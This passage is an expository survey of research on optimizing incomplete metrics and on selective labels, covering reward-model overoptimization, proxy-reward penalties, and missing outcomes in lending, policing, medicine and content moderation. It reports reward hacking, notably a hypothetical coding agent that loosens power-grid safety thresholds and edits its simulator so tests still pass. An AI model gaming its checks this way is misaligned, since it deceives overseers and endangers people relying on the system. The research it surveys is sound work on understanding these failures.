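So if the condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimization eventually pushes people's utility below any given level. In the effort example, which uses square roots, the value can't fall below 10. If the value were ln a + ln b instead, it would be 7.4 at a = 20, 4.6 at a = 99 and zero at a = 99.99, and it would keep falling without limit as b approached zero. The safety of a drug dose is probably more like the logarithm, and the wording of a help page more like the square root.

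Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a way to recognize many problems that meet the condition. They define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. The condition holds if each sensitivity tends to zero without ever rising as its attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to U and C, and the resource needed per added unit of each attribute stays above some positive number. In the effort example, a's sensitivity starts at 0.112 and b's at 0.056, so moving a unit of effort from b to a raises utility. The sensitivities are equal at a = 50, and by a = 80 their starting values have swapped.

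### Testing the assumptions

The strongest assumption, that everything competes with everything else, is false when visible and silent failures share a cause, as with the wrong help article. But competition does occur in trained models. For example, T-Tech's support agent addressed customers' needs less often when the team rewarded only well-supported claims than when it rewarded only coverage.

The theorems also assume that optimization continues until the metric reaches its maximum. Most teams run out of money or ideas long before then, and they may stop while customers are still better off. Reinforcement learning comes closer to meeting this assumption, because training can take thousands of steps toward a higher score without anyone reconsidering the metric.

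Diminishing returns matter too. If the value were a + b, with a + b ≤ 100, shifting effort between the tasks would not change the value, and Theorem 2's condition would fail. Some metrics could still cause harm. If the value were a + 2b, each unit of effort moved from b to a would lower it by one. When the condition fails, at least one incomplete metric is not guaranteed to cause harm, but the team may be using a different one.

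Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration shows how much the effect of optimizing a metric depends on where the attributes start and how low they can fall. A recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The metric covers only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources toward the metric, utility can climb to 20, with each attribute at 5, but it ends at 14.1, when the two measured attributes have all the resources and the other two are at zero. From a wasteful start of 1, 1, 1 and 1, the same optimization would raise utility from 4 to 14.1.

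The paper says that this example meets Theorem 2's conditions, but the squared terms seem to break one of them, because once diversity is below zero, lowering it further uses more of the resource instead of freeing some. The system gains nothing by lowering diversity below zero, so the loss is limited.

The model assumes that the J covered attributes are measured perfectly, which is a best case for the metric. A support dashboard that counts silent failures as resolved falls short of this, because it mismeasures an attribute it covers.

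### Two remedies

One remedy is to keep the omitted attributes constant. If the metric equals utility with those attributes fixed at their starting values, and the machine keeps them there, every gain in the metric is an equal gain in utility. In the effort example, this prevents harm but also progress, because with b held at 80 and no idle effort, a can't rise above 20. The remedy helps only if some resources are unused, or if the metric covers several attributes that the machine can trade against one another. It also requires a way to detect when an omitted attribute changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

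The other is to keep revising the metric. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state and either issues a new metric or switches the machine off, much as OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. If the machine may waste resources, the person can guarantee nothing better than zero gain, by switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning it lowers omitted attributes only when doing so lets it raise measured ones. They then prove that, for small changes, any rise in a metric built from the J most sensitive attributes also raises utility. In the effort example, the person should reward a until it reaches 50 and then stop.

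To do this, she has to know the sensitivities, and in the model she sees the whole state at every check, even though the metric can't include all of it. This method can fix an incomplete metric when people know what it misses, but it doesn't help when everything they see has the same blind spot.

Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If the metric at each step consists of the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine leaves the others unchanged, the process converges to the best feasible state. This assumes that U is concave, that C is convex, and that the requirements of both remedies are met, which is difficult.

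### Optimizing against a learned reward model

The rise and fall in the effort example also appears in experiments. To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers. They then train a reward model to predict those choices and train the chatbot to score well on the reward model. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested what happens as this optimization continues. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimized answers to score well on the proxies while tracking the gold score.

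They used KL divergence, K, to measure how far optimization had moved the chatbot's distribution of answers from the original. The change in gold score followed two curves as a function of d = √K.

- When they sampled n answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest: d(α − βd).
- When they used reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d).

Here α reflects how useful the proxy is at first, and β reflects how quickly it becomes unreliable. Both are fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, while the proxy's score keeps rising.

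Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true reward among possible answers, and p the fraction of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is small, the limit on movement holds the gain back, and otherwise the limit is the data. Data helps slowly. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only 38%.

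They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They report that it accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation. The result supports the early √K rise and suggests increasing K only in step with the logarithm of M. However, the formula is an upper bound, so it can explain why gains stop but not why the gold score falls.

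Their labels also came from the gold model, so each comparison gave information about the true reward. Comparisons by human raters who can't see a certain kind of failure don't give that information. A million of them would let a chatbot move further toward what raters approve of, which could make the unseen failure worse.

The pattern extends beyond the methods tested in 2022. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that models trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, also get worse when they move far from where they started. It also cites a result that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n and related methods.

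KL divergence from the original model does not reliably indicate when the decline begins. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports on training that encourages varied answers instead of penalizing this divergence. At similar KL values, a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized severely, while models of 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters did not immediately collapse. A team therefore can't assume that a KL value that was safe for another model will be safe for its own.

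### When staying close is enough

An incomplete metric can be safe to optimize if the system stays close enough to behavior for which the metric works. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) formalize this in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, the system's behavior before optimization, and require only that the metric and the true reward be positively correlated in the situations that policy encounters. They define reward hacking as optimizing the metric and getting less true reward than the base policy did.

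In one simulation, a few automated cars merge with human traffic. Average speed is a sensible metric there because, among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when researchers optimized it without restraint, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic flowed freely and average speed rose, while the cars on the ramps stayed stuck.

Let P be the improvement in the metric over the base policy and T the improvement in true reward, each in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

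T ≥ (1/r) × (P − √((1 − r²) χ²))

where χ² measures how far the new policy has shifted toward situations that were rare under the old one. Suppose r = 0.8 and the metric improves by 0.9 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, true reward has improved by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.375 and guarantees no improvement. The policy must also stay out of situations that the base policy never reached, because the correlation provides no information about them.

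In practice, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. They compared several penalties in five settings. The table shows true reward, and higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Metric optimized freely | Best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
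| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimizing the metric without a penalty made the true outcome worse in every setting, while training with the best penalty improved it. In traffic control and insulin dosing, the best penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement available from training on the true reward. In pandemic control, where the metric left out the political damage from some decisions, it achieved only 21%. For the chatbot, even the stand-in for the true reward could be hacked if optimized hard enough, so the researchers didn't train on it.

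The kind of penalty mattered too. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the old one in every decision, but over time the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range. Penalties on individual decisions therefore failed to improve on the base policy in insulin dosing and pandemic control, while penalties on the situations the policy reached did better. The usual penalty in chatbot training applies to individual answers, which makes no difference when a conversation is a single reply but could matter for an agent that works through many steps.

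These results are encouraging, but they depend on knowledge that a team with a blind spot doesn't have. The researchers chose the best penalty strength for each setting by looking at true reward. The formula also requires r, the correlation between the metric and the real outcome, which a team can't calculate until it has checked real outcomes in at least a sample of cases.

### Errors that don't matter, and some that help

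Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some wrong scores do no damage during reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of their setting, with one prompt and answers that don't influence one another, the training procedure makes an answer more likely at a rate that depends on

(its current probability) × (its score − the average score).

This quantity governs the answer's "logit", the number the model uses to calculate the answer's probability. If an answer scores below the average, its logit falls, so it usually makes little difference if its score is too low. Scoring errors on very improbable answers also have little effect at first.

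Some scoring errors even speed up learning. Suppose the best answer scores 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and has a probability of 10%, and all others score −1. The average score is about −0.82, and the logit of the mediocre answer grows 89 times as fast as that of the best one. The model can then concentrate on the mediocre answer, which delays learning the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start, and that wrongly giving the mediocre answer the minimum score avoids the delay.

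In a practical version, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had to follow two instructions at once. One scoring rule gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a full point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model could end up learning only that one under the half-point rule, but could learn both under the strict rule. When the instructions were about equally hard, both rules tended to work. In some exceptions the half-point rule worked and the strict rule failed, so this isn't a general case against partial credit.

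The categories are less reassuring for silent failures. Counting a silent failure as a solved problem is a harmful kind of error, because it gives a bad result too high a score and can draw the model toward that result. The protection for improbable answers is also temporary, because the proof limits how probable an answer can be at the start, and that limit shrinks exponentially as training goes on. The traffic policy learned to stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, even though human drivers hardly ever do this.

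Counting a proxy's errors is therefore a poor way to judge it. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the improvement with the reward models' accuracy at ranking answers. Accuracy predicted improvement better in most cases when they ignored errors that their theory classed as unlikely to do harm. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

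### Very capable optimizers

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an agent that knows its environment and fully maximizes a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about. They claim that almost any such proxy leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want.

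They compare two ways of knowing nothing. A robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A superbly capable robot that maximizes an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The researchers write V₀ for the best expected value of acting without any knowledge. They write V̄ for the expected value of maximizing the best objective chosen without any knowledge of people's wishes. They assume V̄ is far below V₀ and call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two. To stay above the threshold, the proxy needs at least

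(1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

bits of information about the true preferences. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with the stated probabilities, σ̄ is the standard deviation of true reward when the agent maximizes the arbitrary objective, and p is the highest average chance that a capable agent can bring about any one particular outcome. Roughly, D is the cost of identifying a safe outcome. Because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, the designer has to identify about 1/p of them.

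Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that runs software for a power grid and scores well if there are few outages and the code passes its simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. They suggest that specifying one outcome for such an agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of them.

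The number of bits required can also be small. With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001 and p = one in a million, the formula gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Describing one outcome in full may take terabytes, but picking out some safe outcome takes that much only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare, and nobody has measured how rare they are.

The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about whether another is. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes with equal value, and argue that a group may be as hard to achieve as its members. That seems doubtful for a broad group such as "the grid stays up", which a capable agent could achieve in many ways.

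Marklund and colleagues conclude that incomplete objectives can still be useful. They prove what they call "Goldilocks' Law": for any positive amount of information, some proxy and some limit on optimization do better than V₀, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. This fits well with Laidlaw and colleagues' results, although the proof doesn't tell a designer how to find the proxy or the limit. The disagreement is about the future, since a tight limit also gives up much of what a more capable system could achieve. Marklund and colleagues suggest continuing to learn people's preferences while the system operates, which is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's revised metric.

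### When incompleteness is harmless

In these models, an incomplete metric is harmless if improving what it measures also improves the unmeasured parts of the outcome or leaves them unchanged. If the measured and unmeasured parts compete, optimizing the metric can still improve the outcome as long as the system starts with slack or has neglected the measured part, and optimization stops before the losses outweigh the gains. A correlation between metric and outcome before optimization helps predict the outcome only while the system's behavior stays close to the behavior that produced the correlation.

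For the support team, Change A is harmless because better answers don't make the service worse for customers who leave silently. Change B does harm because it raises the metric by making the service worse for customers whom staff would have helped. A person who knows how the service works can often guess whether a change will worsen something the metric doesn't measure.

Knowing when to stop is harder. In the effort example, the team can't find the peak without knowing b. How much that matters depends on how bad b can get. A team polishing help pages can risk overshooting and finding out later, but with an insulin controller, someone has to monitor the patient's glucose from the start.

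## Outcomes that earlier decisions left unrecorded

When a court detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have committed another crime if released. Lenders have the same problem, since nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave the problem its name. A "label" is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, so these cases have none.

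The gap affects some of a model's decisions more than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a microlending company as a graduate student. The company could check whether a borrower had repaid when the model would have refused a loan that the loan officers had granted, but it had no repayment record when the model would have granted a loan that they had refused. This made it hard for the company to weigh wider access to credit against its own solvency.

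### Why reweighting can fail

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and they all look the same in the lender's data. Half have secure jobs. The loan officers learn which ones do in conversation but don't record it.

| | Applicants | Approved | Defaults among approved | Defaults if all got loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure job | 500 | 400 | 40 | 50 |
| Insecure job | 500 | 100 | 50 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 90 | 300 |

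A model trained on the approved loans learns a default rate of 18%, but the rate would be 30% if every applicant had received a loan. The usual remedy is to weight each approved loan by 1 divided by its chance of approval, so that it also represents similar applicants the officers refused. In the recorded data, every applicant appears to have had a 50% chance of approval, so every loan gets a weight of 2 and the estimate stays at 18%. If the officers had recorded job security, the weights would be 1.25 for applicants with secure jobs and 5 for those with insecure ones, and the estimate would be 30%.

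If the lender trusts the 18% and approves everyone, it loses money but soon discovers its mistake. If a model instead wrongly rates a group as bad borrowers, the mistake can last forever, because the lender refuses them all and never collects the repayments that would prove the model wrong.

### Retraining on accepted cases

Regular retraining doesn't necessarily correct this second kind of mistake. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example of how badly it can fail. In the example, 90% of applicants are type −1 and 10% are type +1, and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and some maximum B. It gives an applicant of type x the score θx, converts the score into a probability of repayment, and approves anyone who scores at least zero.

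If the lender could see everyone's outcome, the best fit would be θ = 0, and the lender would approve everyone. But if it starts with any θ above zero, it approves only type +1, sees that they all repay, and raises θ to its maximum, B, where it stays through further retraining. With B = 3, the model gives the approved type a 95% chance of repaying and the refused type a 5% chance.

The example is somewhat contrived because the model has to use one number for both types, so the higher it rates one type, the lower it rates the other. A more flexible model could rate the refused type separately, but it would have no data to base that rating on.

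Performative prediction is the study of models that change the behavior they predict. A standard result guarantees that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people react mildly enough and the training loss meets certain conditions. Valdrighi and colleagues show that this guarantee can fail under selective labels, even when applicants don't react to the model at all.

Their remedy keeps refused applicants in the training data. They assign each one a range of possible repayment probabilities in place of the missing outcome, and train the model against a pessimistic estimate based on that range. To narrow the ranges, they assume similar applicants repay at similar rates. If the repayment probability can change by at most L per unit of distance between applicants, a refused applicant at distance d from an accepted one with repayment probability q must have a repayment probability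 between q − Ld and q + Ld. With L = 0.15, q = 0.6 and d = 1, the range is 0.45 to 0.75.

They tested this in a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds of retraining. The average range for refused applicants narrowed to about 8 percentage points, and the method came closer to a model with access to every outcome than four alternatives did. One alternative, which reused data from earlier rounds, did almost exactly as well as training only on accepted applicants.

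However, a lender with a fixed cutoff can't learn L from accepted applicants alone. In the main experiments, the researchers assumed that the lender knows L. In a further experiment, they estimated L from a small set of applicants accepted at random, which is a form of random audit.

### Learning from judges who disagree

When decision-makers disagree, some record outcomes that others would have left unrecorded. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method they call contraction. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, so each judge gets a similar mix of defendants. Out of 100 defendants each, a lenient judge releases 90 and a strict one releases 70, of whom 12 fail to appear in court.

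To compare a model with the strict judge, the researcher takes the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and removes the 20 with the highest risk scores from the model. If 9 of the remaining 70 failed to appear, the model did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The court knows whether each of the 90 appeared, because the lenient judge released them all.

This method works even if the judges relied on information that isn't in the data. But it can't evaluate a model that releases more people than the most lenient judge does. It also credits the model with the lenient judge's ten detentions, which the model might not have made itself.

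*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assignment of cases to decision-makers as an instrumental variable. This requires, among other things, that decision-makers differ in how they treat similar cases and that the assignment is unrelated to unrecorded facts about the case. Random assignment guarantees only the second condition.

A randomized trial can reveal even more. D'Amour's article comments on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who compare people deciding with and without an AI system's advice. Suppose a lender randomly splits 2,000 applicants into two equal groups. Officers without the AI approve 500, of whom 50 default. Officers with the AI approve 600, of whom 60 default. The two groups should contain about the same number of people who would repay. The officers with the AI lent to 540 of them and the officers without it lent to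 450, so those with the AI turned away about 90 fewer good borrowers. The lender can calculate this difference without knowing how many good borrowers it turned away in total.

The calculation assumes that a borrower's repayment depends on whether he gets the loan, not on who or what made the decision. The lender also can't use it to determine exactly what would happen if the model decided alone. If the model would approve 80 people whom the officers refused, anywhere from none to all 80 of them might default. Combining the two groups of a trial can narrow that range, as D'Amour explains, but it can't eliminate it.

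### Child-welfare calls and unanimous experts

These methods don't help where all the decision-makers agree. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no lenient judge to learn from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that reweighting then fails even if the data include everything the judges knew, because no weight can make up for a type of case that has no recorded outcomes.

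Researchers studied a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives more than 15,000 calls a year. A call worker decides whether each report should be investigated. If a report is investigated, the data show whether the child was placed outside the home within the next two years. If the worker dismisses the call, the researchers treat the outcome as unknown. The data covered 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with over 800 facts about each.

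De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed treating the workers' near-unanimous decisions as correct. They trained one model to predict whether a worker would investigate. When the predicted chance was below 5%, they added the case to the training data as one that didn't lead to placement. On the real data this didn't change overall accuracy, because few dismissals were that predictable.

The researchers then altered the data so that workers dismissed many more calls, always correctly. A model trained only on investigated calls now did poorly on the calls that workers had confidently dismissed, and testing it only on investigated calls didn't reveal the problem. A test that counted the workers' dismissals as correct did reveal it. The dismissals were correct by construction in the altered data, but in the real county the same test can't show whether the workers were right, because it assumes they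 were. If the workers all share a mistaken belief, a model trained with this method learns it too.

The later paper *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) considers risks that placement doesn't measure. A child at serious risk may not be placed, because social workers can help the family without separating it or because the investigator's visit reduces the risk. The researchers found cases that call workers treated as high-risk but that models trained to predict placement did not. The hotline's data lack outcomes for dismissed calls, and the outcome they do record covers only part of what the workers are trying to prevent.

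### Patrols that find crime where they go

In policing, a gap in the record can widen with each round of decisions. Predictive policing software directs patrols based on past incidents, and the patrols then add what they find to the record. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn of colored balls.

A town has two areas, A and B, and one police officer. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B. Every day, the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the corresponding area. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of that color. On each visit, she finds a crime with probability *a* in A and *b* in B, which are the true crime rates. The goal is to send patrols to each area in proportion to its crime rate.

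If *a* = *b*, the share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each color, the final share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With many starting balls, which represent a long history, the share stays close to its starting value. In the data from Oakland, California, the two busiest areas had 609 and 379 recorded incidents. If the urn starts with those numbers, about 62% of patrols will go to the first area indefinitely, even if crime is equal in both.

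Now suppose the rates differ, and let x be the share of red balls. When the officer adds a ball, the chance that it is red is

ax / (ax + b(1 − x))

If *a* is greater than *b*, the chance that the next record comes from A is larger than A's current share, *x*, for every *x* between 0 and 1. New records therefore tend to raise A's share, which approaches 100%. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the urn eventually sends every patrol to B, although the correct share for B is about 52%.

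This result describes the long run, which may take a very long time to reach. By a rough calculation that ignores chance, if each area in that example starts with ten records, the police have to record about 30,000 crimes before B has twice as many records as A. The drift is faster if the software discards old records. In a simulation with the Oakland data, where each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, the urn eventually sent all patrols to the busiest area, although that area's correct share was 56.7% when compared with the second-busiest area.

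Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, because they enter the record whether or not a patrol is there. If finds have weight w and reports have weight v, and both reflect the true rates, the share settles where

x = (wax + va) / (w(ax + b(1 − x)) + v(a + b))

With equal weights and the rates that Ensign and colleagues estimated for the two busiest areas, x is about 59.9%, so reports remove most but not all of the error in this case.

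Ensign and colleagues correct the rest by discarding some of the finds. When the officer finds a crime in A, she records it with probability 1 − x, the current share of the other area. She records a find in B with probability x. The chance of a new red ball on any day is then x × *a* × (1 − x), and the chance of a new black ball is (1 − x) × *b* × x. The ratio of these chances is *a* to *b* whatever x is, so the urn moves toward the correct share. Suppose 90% of patrols go to A and officers find a crime on 20% of visits to either area. Over 1,000 days they find about 180 crimes in A and 20 in B, and the rule keeps about 18 of each.

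The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and that any reports from residents in the data also reflect the true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that their solution might not work without this assumption. The police also have to keep visiting both areas, because the correction has no discovered crimes to keep from an area they never patrol.

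### The Oakland simulation and the replies to it

Ensign and colleagues built on a 2016 article by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, *To predict and serve?*, which simulated the use of the commercial program PredPol in Oakland. PredPol assumes that each crime temporarily raises the chance of more nearby. Lum and Isaac gave it police records of drug crimes and compared its predictions with estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. The program would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac added the crimes that extra patrols would find, the predictions moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

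Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of the program 300 times on the same data. Its predictions varied widely from run to run. When the researchers filtered the finds as in the urn model, the predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio.

PredPol's defenders replied that the company based its predictions on crimes such as burglary and car theft, which victims usually report, and not on drug crimes or arrests. If so, crimes that police discover themselves have almost no weight in the urn model, and the feedback loop largely disappears. The software would still miss crimes that victims don't report. However, Ensign and colleagues describe the program's data as including both reported crimes and crimes that police discover.

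In a randomized trial of predictive policing software in Los Angeles, reported in 2018, PredPol co-founder Jeffrey Brantingham and two colleagues found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when officers used the software's predictions and days when they used a human analyst's. This is evidence that the software didn't make arrests more skewed than existing practice did. It doesn't show that police records were accurate, since the analysts relied on them too.

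### Verification bias in medicine

In medicine, people evaluating a test often know the true diagnosis only for patients who also had a more definitive test. The resulting error, called verification bias, can make a poor test look excellent.

Suppose 1,000 patients take a quick test, and 100 of them have the disease. The test flags 60 of the 100, so its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, is 60%. It wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors then give a definitive test to every flagged patient but only 10% of the rest.

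| Quick test | Patients | Got the definitive test | Found diseased | Found healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 850 | 85 | 4 | 81 |

The hospital knows of 64 diseased patients, of whom the quick test flagged 60, so its apparent sensitivity is 94%. The hospital doesn't know about the other 36 diseased patients. The same selection makes the test look worse at clearing healthy people. It cleared 81 of the 171 healthy patients the hospital knows about, or 47%, but it cleared 90% of all healthy patients.

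Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983 that applies the disease rate among verified patients with a given test result to all patients with that result. Of the 85 unflagged patients who got the definitive test, 4 had the disease. The same rate among all 850 unflagged patients gives 40 missed cases, so the corrected sensitivity is 60/(60 + 40), or 60%.

The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only four cases. If doctors had happened to find two, the estimated sensitivity would be 75%, and with six it would be 50%. The correction also assumes that, among patients with the same result and the same recorded characteristics, doctors don't choose the sicker ones for the definitive test. If they used their judgment and found 20 of the 40 missed cases by testing 85 patients, the formula would estimate 200 missed cases and a sensitivity of 23%. The uncorrected figure of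 75% would be closer to the true 60%. To use the correction safely, the hospital needs to know why doctors tested the patients they did, or choose some patients at random.

### When a model ranks patients backward

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how doctors' hidden information can cause a model to rank untested patients in the wrong order, in addition to distorting an error rate.

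They studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. Some forms show clearly on an electrocardiogram (ECG), while others can occur with a normal ECG. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by examining the coronary arteries with a catheter, which they do only for selected patients.

Suppose a form of the disease that the ECG can't detect affects 10% of patients, whether their ECG is normal or abnormal. Doctors catheterize everyone with an abnormal ECG. For patients with a normal ECG, they decide from symptoms and blood tests, catheterizing 80% of those who have this form of the disease and 10% of those who don't. Of the catheterized patients with a normal ECG, 47% then have it, compared with 10% of those with an abnormal ECG. A model trained on the catheterized patients, with only the ECG as input, therefore learns to predict a higher risk when the ECG is normal. Among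 patients with a normal ECG whom doctors didn't catheterize, the rate is 2.4%.

Schubert and colleagues simulated a similar situation and measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.378 among untested patients. Weighting the training cases by their chance of being tested, estimated from the information available to the model, did not change this score. The score rose to 0.638 when the weights also used information that only the doctors had.

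They then trained three ECG models on real emergency patients who had been catheterized. Among catheterized patients, the models predicted who would soon need a stent or bypass surgery with an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770. For untested patients, whose coronary arteries nobody had examined, the researchers checked who died or had another major cardiac event within 30 days. The models predicted these events with an AUROC of 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than chance. There were 65,854 untested visits and 2,437 that led to catheterization.

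This comparison changes both the patients and the outcome, so selective testing may not be the only cause of the fall in AUROC. To examine the cause, the researchers trained more models on a Chinese dataset in which everyone had undergone angiography, an X-ray of the coronary arteries. Three models trained to recognize types of heart attack had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709 among the untested American patients. One trained to recognize unstable angina, which often leaves no trace on the ECG, had an AUROC of 0.310. In the tenth of patients it rated at lowest risk, 34.3% had a major event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% in the tenth it rated at highest risk.

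The contrast fits the researchers' explanation, but the unstable-angina model may also have learned to give low scores to ECGs with signs of a heart attack, because its training data counted heart attack patients as negatives. It scored below chance, at 0.402, for the same events even among the American patients who had been catheterized, so moving to untested patients can't account for the whole reversal. In either case, a hospital that tested these models only on catheterized patients would have missed how badly some of them ranked other patients.

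### Facebook's proactive rate

Content moderators face a similar problem because they know about only the harmful posts that software or a user has found. For years Facebook publicized its "proactive rate" for hate speech, which is the percentage of posts it acted on that its own systems had found before users reported them. The rate was 23.6% when the company first published it and over 97% in 2021.

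Like the 94% sensitivity in the medical example, this figure leaves undetected cases out of the denominator. Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts. Facebook's systems find 485 of them, and users report another 15. Facebook removes these 500, and the other 9,500 stay up. The proactive rate is 97%, but Facebook has removed only 5% of the hate speech. The proactive rate would rise if users stopped reporting posts.

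The real figures may have been close to this. In 2021, documents that former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed and *Wall Street Journal* reporting revealed internal estimates that the company was acting on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech.

Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied that the right measure was prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of hate speech. He put it at 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000, and said it had fallen by almost half over three quarters. He also argued that counting removals left out other actions, such as showing suspect posts to fewer people.

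Rosen had good reason to prefer prevalence. Facebook estimates it by having reviewers check a sample of views, whether or not anyone has flagged the posts, so the estimate can include hate speech that the detection systems missed. It also gives more weight to posts that many people see. But it depends on the company's definition of hate speech and on reviewers who can recognize it in many languages. An average over all views can also hide a small group of users who see a lot of hate speech. The low prevalence and the low removal rate are consistent, because hate speech can be a tiny share of what people view even if most of it stays up.

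In January 2025 Meta loosened its hate speech rules and renamed them "hateful conduct" rules. It also announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations, and that it would act on less serious ones only after a user reported them. Meta's integrity report for the first quarter of 2025 still used prevalence, and put bullying and harassment at 0.07% to 0.08% of Facebook views, up from 0.06% to 0.07%. Hateful conduct figures from before and after the rule change are hard to compare. Prevalence can fall because the rules now allow some posts that reviewers would once have counted, and the proactive rate can fall because Meta has stopped looking for some violations.

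## Systems that change the record of their own failures

In the cases above, the decisions of loan officers, judges and doctors determined which outcomes went unrecorded. A system's own behavior can also determine this, as when Change B turned visible handovers into silent departures. If a behavior keeps some failures out of the training data, training can favor that behavior.

### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

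Cursor makes a code editor with its own AI model, Composer, which reads files, runs terminal commands and edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains Composer on its live users. This is Cursor's account of its own product.

Developers mostly train coding models in simulated environments. But it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, so Cursor also uses real sessions. It collects billions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) from sessions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts the model. It then runs the new version through a set of tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

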